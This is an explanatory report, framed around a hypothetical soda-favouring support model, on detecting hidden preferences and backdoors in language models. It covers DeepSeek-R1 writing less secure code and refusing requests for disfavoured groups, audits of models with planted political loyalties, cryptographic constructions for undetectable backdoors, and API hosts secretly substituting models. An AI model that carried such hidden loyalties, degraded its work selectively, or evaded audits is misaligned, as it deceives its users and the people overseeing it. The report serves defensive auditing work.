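A slant can also affect work unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks under 121 different descriptions of the client and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in all (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). The descriptions had no bearing on the tasks. A second language model rated how vulnerable the code was. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

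With no description of the client, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities, a rise of 8.2 percentage points. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". Each description had only 250 answers, so the 27.2% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. This also seems to be the largest rise among the 121 descriptions, so it is probably an overestimate. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its size, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

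In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning text, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

DeepSeek trained those weights, but CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company set out to produce insecure code. CrowdStrike tentatively suggests that training the model to follow the Party's positions also taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits, which then degraded its unrelated work. Nobody has tested this explanation on DeepSeek's training data. CrowdStrike found a similar and often stronger effect in a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which makes it harder to generalise from CTGT's reassuring result.

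A security company found the pattern about ten months after the model's release, and only because it guessed which groups to mention. A customer in Tibet would have seen code that looked finished and a firm assurance that the code followed best practice. Counting how often a model names or praises something, as the soda test does, would not reveal this kind of preference.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

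The cases found so far trace back to a developer or someone inside it. The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt by outsiders to insert a preference. Its roughly 150 websites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

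The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated the falsehoods. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed both the figure and what it meant. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two cities, and coded the 416 answers by hand. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Four answers used such a link to support a falsehood.

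The gap between 33% and 5% is smaller than it looks, because the two teams counted different things. NewsGuard chose obscure questions and did not publish its full list. Its critics say it also counted some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. Only five of the 13 questions in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* came from NewsGuard, and three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Asking one question four times also adds less information than asking four different questions.

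Alyukov and colleagues argue that the citations result from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot with web search finds whatever is there. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions and 20 to equally narrow questions about claims found only on Pravda sites. The researchers reason that if the network had successfully influenced the models, the citations would appear across all kinds of questions. This inference is weaker than their counts, because someone who wanted to influence a model with little effort would pick topics with little competing text, and their paper allows that people can create data voids on purpose. The answers would look the same whether the network exploited a gap deliberately or filled it by accident.

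The answers also don't show whether the false claims came from the models' training data or from a live search. This matters to the food-delivery company because its model has no web search, so such claims could reach it only through training data, including the base model's. Even the researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic write only of a "potential intent", in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

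### Why the lack of confirmed insertions proves little

None of these investigations found a third party that had secretly trained a preference into a model in public use. PoisonGPT, the altered model on Hugging Face, was a demonstration. American officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors, but Semafor notes that no solid evidence has established this. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the warning vague and replies that the same is true of AI systems from any country. He has a point, and it is a reason to check more models.

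The known cases came to light in ways that would mostly fail for the soda preference:

| Case | Party responsible | Was intent shown? | What exposed it | Would that expose the soda preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's system prompt, May 2025 | Someone with access to xAI's prompts | Yes, on xAI's account; the motive is unknown | Answers on unrelated topics | Hardly, at a leakage rate of 2% |
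| Grok 4 and Musk's posts | xAI | No | A search query that users could read | No, because the model runs no searches |
| Slant in Chinese models | Developers under state rules; publishers of state media | In part | Testers who knew which topics to try | Only if someone thinks of drinks |
| Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No; CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely | 30,250 prompts built around suspected topics | Only if someone thinks of drinks |
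| Pravda network | The network's operators | No, only suspected | Public websites with few readers | Only if someone had planted the text in public |

Suppose that there are $n$ models with an inserted preference and that each has an independent probability $d$ of public exposure. The probability that the public hears of none is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If ten such models exist and each has a 5% chance of exposure, the probability that none is exposed is about 60%. At a 50% chance of exposure, it falls to 0.1%. The lack of public cases is therefore good evidence against crude insertions in popular chatbots, which thousands of people probe for political bias every day. It is very weak evidence about a customer-service model that one company uses and nobody outside has examined. A company that did find a paid-for preference might also settle quietly with its contractor.

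Nobody knows how many models have been examined for hidden preferences, so these cases can't show how common such preferences are. A defender has to decide how thoroughly to check a model based mostly on what an attacker would gain by inserting a preference and how much damage it could do.

### Which models to check first

Judging the risk starts with who gains from the preference, and for the soda model that gain can be roughly estimated. If 10,000 customers a month ask what to drink, raising the preference rate from 8% to 82% produces 7,400 extra recommendations. If a fifth of those lead to a sale and each sale earns the soda's maker 50 cents, the preference is worth $740 a month. Few people would risk a lawsuit for that. But if the contractor has sold the same model to 200 delivery companies of similar size, the preference is worth $148,000 a month, which could make bribing the contractor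 worth the risk. The company should therefore ask who else uses the model. The gain from a political preference may not be financial, and a state or a party could be willing to pay far more per changed answer.

Even a model's publisher often doesn't know how many people use it. Uren reports that in August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. That figure excludes copies that companies run on their own servers. A preference in a popular base model can reach people who have never heard of the model, through products with a different name.

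The risk depends as much on what the model is allowed to do as on how many people it reaches. A customer can ignore a suggested drink, but if the model can add the drink to the order, some customers will pay for it without noticing. The risk is higher still when the model writes code, screens job applicants or approves payments and nobody reviews each result, because an error takes effect before anyone can object.

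Country of origin is a poorer guide than any of these. It can help testers decide which topics to test first, and in which language, but it would not have led anyone to Grok's system prompt, and it is irrelevant to the risk that a contractor takes money from a soda maker.

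## Searching when the topic is unknown

Whoever gave the soda model its preference can check the result with only 110 questions. They can ask 50 about drinks to confirm that the preference is there, and 60 on other subjects to confirm that it doesn't affect those answers. The food-delivery company could ask the same questions, but it doesn't know to ask about drinks. Talaei and colleagues consider this asymmetry between attacker and defender the core difficulty of detection.

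### Reaching the topic and recognising it

The size of the asymmetry can be estimated, although the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that one topic in 2,000 reveals the preference and that a tester picks topics at random. Each pick misses with probability 0.9995, so the probability that 500 picks all miss is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.78$$

For a 95% chance of reaching the topic at least once, the probability of missing it every time has to fall to 5%:

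$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9995} \approx 6{,}000$$

This is more than 2,000 because random picks repeat topics. A tester with a complete list of what a model might favour could go through it once and be certain of reaching the right topic, but nobody has such a list.

The figure of one in 2,000 depends on how the tester chooses topics. A tester who works through what customers can order might reach drinks within 20 topics, but one who samples refund tickets may never reach them. The figure also depends on how carefully the attacker confined the preference to drinks. If it has spread to sweets and party snacks, so that ten topics in 2,000 bring out the soda, a tester who picks 500 topics has only about an 8% chance of missing all ten.

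Reaching the topic isn't enough, because the tester must also notice that the answers are unusual. Suppose the base model names a particular soda in 10% of its answers about drinks and the suspected model names it in 20%. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

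Here $p_0$ is 0.10, $p_1$ is 0.20 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.15. The tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models do not differ (the significance level), which sets $z_\alpha$ at 1.96. The tester also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of this size (the power), which sets $z_\beta$ at 0.84. The result is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96\times 0.505 + 0.84\times 0.5)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 200$$

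That calculation is for one topic chosen in advance. If the tester repeats the test on 1,000 topics, a clean model will produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the 1,000 tests, allowing each a rate of only 0.005%. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 4.06 and the requirement to about 610 answers from each model on each topic.

Someone who knows the topic therefore needs about 400 answers from the two models together, and someone with 1,000 candidate topics needs about 1.2 million. Most of the increase comes from the number of topics, since correcting for multiple comparisons only triples the answers needed per topic. The tester doesn't know which brand the model favours either, but tallying ten brands on every topic only raises the requirement from 610 to about 740 answers per model per topic.

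A strong preference is much easier to recognise. At the soda model's invented rates of 8% and 82%, roughly 20 answers per model and topic are enough, even with the correction. Testing 1,000 topics would then take 40,000 short answers, which is affordable for a company that can run both models itself. For a preference this strong, the main problem is making sure the list of topics includes drinks.

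The attacker can respond by weakening the preference, but a weaker preference brings in less money. By the earlier sales estimate, a rise of only 10 percentage points would earn the soda's maker about $100 a month from one delivery company, instead of $740.

### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger measured how much it helps an auditor to know part of the answer. They tested their Qwen-2.5 models, whose loyalty to one politician is meant to appear only when the user holds extreme views. In new conversations of this kind, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). The models behaved normally at least 97.5% of the time when the conversation concerned the right politician but the user wasn't extreme, and at least 99% of the time when an extreme user supported a different politician.

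This selectivity came largely from training examples in which the model refused. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them behaved normally in only 78% and 81% of these two kinds of conversation, and its mistakes mostly involved politicians who resembled the principal. An attacker who adds such examples makes a tester less likely to find the preference by chance while asking about related topics.

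The audits used only the models' answers. Lamerton and Roger tried five static techniques, meaning prompts that do not adapt to the replies. They asked a model directly about its loyalty, began its answer for it, began a supposedly private scratchpad for it, prompted it without the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge. The table gives the highest detection rate any technique reached on any of the three models, after the researchers checked the positives by hand.

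| Level | What the auditor knows | Equivalent for the soda model | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | It may be hiding something | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | It may favour someone's product | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | It favours something when customers ask about drinks | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | It favours this brand of soda, in unknown situations | 17% |
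| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | It favours this brand when customers ask about drinks | 33% |

Zero detections in 30 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives zero detections in 150 answers for each model, which lowers the limit to about 2%. That limit is somewhat too low, because each technique used only ten different prompts, three times each.

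The scoring also made detection hard at the lower levels. An answer counted only if it revealed the politician, the activation condition and the behaviour. A level 1 auditor had to get all three from the model, while a level 4 auditor had already put the politician's name in the question. Part of the rise from 0% to 17% may therefore be due to auditors at higher levels having less to discover.

The zero at level 3 gives the food-delivery company little reason to worry. Most of these techniques ask the model to describe its own loyalty, and a model can have a preference it cannot describe. Someone who knew the soda preference concerned drinks would ask the model for a drink 50 times and count the brands.

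Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an investigator agent that holds whole conversations with a model and adapts to its replies. They ran it 20 times per model and level. At levels 1 to 3 the loyal behaviour never appeared in its conversations, and Petri's own scores didn't reliably separate trained models from untrained ones.

At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw apparently loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations with the three trained models, from smallest to largest, but in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no inserted loyalty. Petri was playing angry extremists who wanted help, and the small model often helped. An auditor who examined only the trained model could therefore have mistaken ordinary compliance for loyalty. With only 20 conversations per model, the gap between 70% and 40% could be chance, so it does not show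 that training made the small model safer.

Two safeguards are comparing the model with its base and substituting other names for the suspected one. Lamerton and Roger repeated the static audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal. The detection rate was 18% for the principal and 4–8% for the others. A tester who suspects the soda model can likewise ask about rival brands.

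An auditor who doesn't know the politician or the condition would have to try every combination of the two. With 100 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, that makes 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this too expensive and recommend starting with the most likely possibilities. They had more success examining the training data.

Their models may be unusually hard to catch because the loyalty doesn't appear consistently, which also makes them less dangerous. It appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations, even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. A better-trained loyalty would do more harm but might also appear in more audits. The soda preference appears whenever an ordinary customer asks for a drink, so a tester who tries everyday topics is far more likely to find it than the loyalty.

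### What the theorems on undetectable backdoors prove

The failed audits don't settle whether a better audit would succeed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors, no efficient audit can. In its main example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

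One of their theorems covers auditors with black-box access. It assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe. The construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The trainer adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the output. An auditor without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so no feasible number of queries will trigger the change.

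This works for any classifier, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the checking logic as easy to find by white-box inspection of the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues have another theorem for auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. It applies to a particular kind of classifier with one hidden layer:

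$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The honest algorithm draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. The dishonest trainer follows the same algorithm on the same data but draws the random numbers from a rigged distribution. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as the lattice problems. The rigged numbers share a secret pattern, so adding one secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a period. This changes the sign of each term and flips the classification.

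*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this theorem needs a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pretrained language model do not come from one. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

Later work has extended the result, with other restrictions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers, and its guarantee holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. But the first layer must be random and stay frozen during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The backdoor also lets its owner find pairs of different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is unlike promoting a brand. Bogdanov and colleagues report that another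 construction does cover some language models. However, it relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and even the honest models must contain scrambled programs.

The definition of undetectability is a more basic obstacle to hiding a soda preference this way. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the affected inputs must make up a vanishingly small share of ordinary data, because otherwise an ordinary accuracy test would reveal a problem. Customers ask about drinks every day, and the preference would have to affect those conversations to sell soda. An attacker could hide a preference that appears only in response to a signed message, but then only people with the key would see it.

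"Hard" also has a stricter meaning in the theorems than in the arithmetic above. The theorems concern searches that would take longer than anyone could wait on any computer. A search that takes 6,000 topics or a million answers is expensive for a small company but efficient in the cryptographic sense.

How the attacker inserts the behaviour also affects whether a defender can find it. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who teach a model a trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. Any training procedure that succeeds at this has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either.

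Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules about sequences of 16 numbers. One rule depended on a single secret position in the sequence. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers. The attacker's and defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy on this rule, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

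The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that getting them remains difficult. For the soda model, an example would be a question that triggers the model's preference for the soda, and a company with a handful of those would already know the topic.

The contractor controls the weights and the random numbers used in training as well as the labels. Other researchers have written cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model, so that nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor. But according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, that construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability. None of these results shows that a contractor can give a working language model an everyday brand preference that no audit could find.

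### Guessing the topic and measuring a difference

Talaei and colleagues claim that unless the defender knows the topic, "no detection method can reliably surface a stealth preferential bias", whether it examines text, internal representations or weights. They don't prove this, and their experiments test only part of it. Both investigator agents they tested work from a model's answers. They report no test of a method that reads activations, though they write in their survey of earlier work that such methods can reveal hidden properties without predefined categories.

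Their results for text are less bleak than the claim suggests. Before any amplification, and without being told the topic, Petri named the Fanta preference in 33% of 30 sessions and a preference for owls in a similar model in 37%. Another agent, AuditBench Investigator, named them in 17% and 13%. On a small Qwen model, Petri's rates were only 8% for Fanta and 12% for owls.

These figures probably overstate how well a real search would go. Petri's instructions said that someone had planted a preference, and two of the five versions listed everyday categories that included drinks and animals, so Petri was choosing among perhaps a dozen categories rather than 2,000. In about a quarter of the sessions, Petri also reported a bias towards nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. A defender would see the planted preference reported in 33% of sessions and the nuclear one in about 25%, with little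 reason to believe the first over the second. Running the same agent on the base model would help, because a finding that also appears there cannot come from the contractor's training.

The claim is therefore a reasonable warning about reliability when the examiner has only the model's answers, but it conflates two tasks if it is applied to every method. An examiner who looks for the preference in answers has to ask a question that brings it out, which takes a guess at the topic or a long search. Measuring how the suspected model differs from its base model requires no such guess.

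Talaei and colleagues argue that training cannot confine its effect perfectly to one topic, so the suspected model gives slightly different probabilities from the base on every prompt, including prompts about lost parcels. The food-delivery company can run both models on any text and calculate how far their probabilities diverge. Activations and weights allow similar comparisons.

Output probabilities also let the tester compare the models on far more topics for the same money. If the answer is a single token, one computation per model shows whether that token's probability is 10% or 20%, so the tester doesn't have to count 200 answers.

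But a difference from the base isn't necessarily a hidden preference, since the company paid the contractor to change the model. The size of the difference can also be misleading, as Lamerton and Roger's results show. They trained further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on data in which ordinary conversations outnumbered the loyal ones by at least seven to one. On ordinary text, these versions diverged from the base about five times as much as the original loyal version did, at 0.021–0.024 nats against 0.004. Yet they showed the loyalty slightly less often, in 56–65% of the conversations meant to trigger it. A company that rejected models with a divergence above, for example, 0.01 nats would have rejected these versions and accepted the more loyal original.

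The examiner therefore has to work out what the difference is. Talaei and colleagues' method, Distill to Detect, amplifies the difference until an investigator agent can name the favoured thing. Any such comparison also needs the right base model, because if the company uses the wrong version, the changes between versions will be mixed in with the contractor's changes.

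## Confirming the model's origin and securing the access an audit needs

The contractor's paperwork names a base model, and every comparison with the base depends on that name being right. The company should download the named version itself from the account of the developer that released it, because anyone can upload a copy. In *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the engineer Mihai Maruseac notes that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious versions to show that a familiar name is little reason to trust a model.

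### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single weight changes the number completely. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with a given hash, and trying files at random would take about $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ attempts. If the company's copy of the base model has the hash that the developer published, it is identical to the developer's file. The company should get that hash from a source separate from the download page, because someone who can replace the file there can usually replace the hash too.

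A model consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and often a chat template. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual way to verify them all, a manifest that lists every file with its hash. Comparing the files with the manifest reveals a change to the template as clearly as a change to the weights.

Hashes can't confirm that the contractor started from the declared base, because even one step of fine-tuning changes the hash completely. The contractor can partly solve this by delivering its adapter as a separate file. The company then attaches the adapter to its own verified copy of the base, so the adapter is the only new set of weights to examine. After delivery, the company can hash the files it tests and hash them again before launch. If the hashes differ, it is about to launch something it hasn't tested.

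A digital signature shows who vouches for a hash. In RSA, an older scheme that is still common, the signer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. The signer computes a signature $s$ from the hash $h$, and anyone can reverse the calculation:

$$s = h^d \bmod N, \qquad h = s^e \bmod N$$

With the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, a hash of 5 gives the signature $5^7 \bmod 33 = 14$. A buyer computes $14^3 \bmod 33 = 5$ and sees that the result matches the file's hash. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out $d$ from the published numbers. Real schemes also pad the hash before signing it.

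A valid signature shows that whoever holds the secret key signed exactly these files, but the signer may have inserted a preference first. If the contractor trained in the soda preference and then signed the model, the check will succeed. The signature would still help in a dispute, because the contractor could hardly claim that someone else had altered the model after delivery.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced a common format for signing models. Signers can use ordinary key pairs, certificates or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage a long-term key. The hashing scheme and signature format are the same whichever method they use.

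Adoption of model signing is still patchy. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, has worked with the project to sign models on upload and verify them on its servers. In July 2026, Maruseac named only these two hubs as adopters. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the frameworks that load models, such as PyTorch, but 15 months later Maruseac still described this as a possibility.

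### Recording what went into the model

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets, adapters and tools, with their versions and preferably their hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that developers already use to list software components, have fields for models and datasets. For the soda model, the list would include the base model, the files of support conversations, any model that generated them, the adapter, the chat template and the compression tool.

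The list depends on its author's honesty. A contractor who took money from a soda maker won't add an entry for the conversations that promote its soda. But a list gives the company specific claims to check, and the company can act on a false entry more easily than on a failure to disclose anything.

People now often compile these lists by scanning files or searching through spreadsheets. Maruseac wants each training step to produce a signed statement of its inputs and outputs, from which software could generate the list. Version 2 of OMS is meant to hold these statements in a single file, such as a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. One early proposal put each signed statement on its own line, but anyone could then delete a line unnoticed because the remaining signatures would still be valid.

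The record also has to continue after delivery. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a model without retraining. Microsoft therefore advises comparing every version with its declared base before deployment and again after each update. Tampering can leave traces in logs and revision histories, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out, but only if someone keeps those records.

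### Testing whether the declared base is the real one

If the contractor delivers a merged model, statistical tests can show whether it descends from the declared base. The strongest tests use the weights. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so two models trained from different random starting weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning keeps the units in the base's order. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that pairs up the most similar units of two models and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. The result is a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models' starting weights had been independent.

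Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base. A dishonest contractor could defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' second version compares two sets of activations that any such shuffle reorders in the same way. It also found every related pair, and it still worked when they retrained individual layers from scratch. Its output isn't guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs.

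Both versions treat a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, because the student can start from its own random weights. A positive result also shows only that two models are related. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will match each other, so the company still has to check which published model has the closest weights.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the answers. They send $T$ random prompts to both models and calculate the share on which the first token agrees:

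$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big]$$

Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, the test checks whether the suspected model agrees with the declared base significantly more than with any of several unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs it flagged were related (its precision), and it caught 80–90% of the related pairs (its recall). The precision depends on the share of related pairs among those tested, so it isn't the probability that a particular contractor is telling the truth. Nikolić and colleagues did not test models altered to evade detection.

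A company that has the weights should prefer the weight-based test. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, CodeLlama's output probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than an unrelated model's did, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2. If the company is considering several possible bases, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a test that returns a set of likely parents.

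### When the model sits behind an API

The company runs the soda model itself but may later pay a host to run it. The contractor may have bought a teacher model's answers through an API, in which case it may not know which model generated its training data.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They sent identifying questions to 24 endpoints, each a single model from a single reseller, and compared the answers with those of known models. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. In a trial on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But the trial covered only three kinds of swap, and a few of the 11 endpoints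 matched a newer or more expensive model than the one advertised, which a cheating reseller would have little reason to supply.

Passing the test did not guarantee the same service either. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation among ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many developers' models. The researchers' classifier attributed 97% of the official GPT-5's answers to GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. A low share suggests that the gateway substituted another model, though changed settings or added instructions could also lower it.

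The results were much better on OpenRouter, which discloses the provider that handles each request. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Of 96 endpoints serving open-weight models, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One of the other four served Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It usually identified itself as Gemma, and its billed token counts exactly matched Gemma's. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Another endpoint probably just had the model's reasoning switched off, and the remaining two cases are unresolved.

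A host can insert a hidden preference more directly by adding text to the prompt than by swapping the model, since one sentence was enough to create the Fanta teacher. Parikh looked for added text by checking the number of input tokens billed. Of 95 endpoints, 19 billed more input tokens for the same message than most other hosts of the same model, and 15 of those 19 were serving the model they claimed. The bill for a one-line question listed 1,247 input tokens for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 for GPT-4o. The bill doesn't reveal the content of the added text, and it can omit some of it. For example, five models could give the current date although their bills showed no added tokens.

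A host can also substitute another model for only some requests. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then counts the extreme cases. When another model answered one in ten of 200 requests, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 honest endpoints. These simulations swapped requests at random, so a host that diverted only questions about drinks could go undetected unless the 200 requests included enough such questions.

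Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that a host can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a buyer should write some of its own questions. They also found that text classifiers could not distinguish compressed models from the originals, with accuracy close to 50%. Hosts could offer stronger proof by running models on secure hardware that issues a signed statement of what it has loaded, but customers can't set this up themselves.

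Even a sound test result can go out of date, because the model behind an API can change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in just over four months. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that hosts of the same open-weight model can differ in compression, context length and safety filters, so a contract with a host should specify more than the model's name.

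### What to put in the contract

The table shows which checks each kind of access permits.

| Access | Checks it permits | Does the company have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Counting brands on chosen topics; identifying a model behind an API; answer-based lineage tests | Yes |
| Output probabilities | Measuring differences from the base on any text; noticing changes at a host | Yes, while it runs the model itself |
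| Weights and activations | Hashes and signatures; weight-based lineage tests; reading activations; comparing weights | Yes |
| Training data and records | Searching for the soda; tracing suppliers and teacher models | No |
| Verified base | Separating the contractor's changes from what was already there | Yes, once the hash matches |

The company could lose much of this access by moving to a host. In March 2025, four of the 11 API services that Cai and colleagues surveyed gave no output probabilities, and the other seven gave them for at most the top 20 tokens.

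The law does little to make up for gaps in training records. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning (manipulated training data) and model poisoning (manipulated pretrained components). Article 25 requires providers of such systems to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access they need. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A chatbot that recommends drinks would not normally belong to either category.

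US guidance is closer to the problem but doesn't bind the contractor. In May 2025, American security agencies and their foreign partners published *AI Data Security*, which advises buyers to seek assurances that a model's training data contained nothing known to be compromised. A White House order of July 2025 says that developers of models sold to federal agencies should not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A memorandum that December told agencies to put this into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It concerns ideology, not soda, but a private buyer can borrow the idea. The food-delivery company could ask for these terms:

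- The contractor names the base by publisher, version and hash, and delivers its adapter separately.
- It signs a manifest of each delivery and update, including the chat template.
- It hands over the training conversations and logs, and names whoever supplied the conversations, any model that wrote them and the service through which it reached that model.
- It declares any payment connected with what the model recommends, and confirms that there are no others.
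- The company may test the model in any way and show it to an outside examiner.
- Any future host discloses its system prompt and compression settings, provides output probabilities and announces changes in advance.

If the contractor objects that the conversations contain other clients' personal data, an independent examiner could read them on the contractor's machines. If the contractor refuses that too, the company will at least know before it pays which checks it cannot run.

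## Checking the training data

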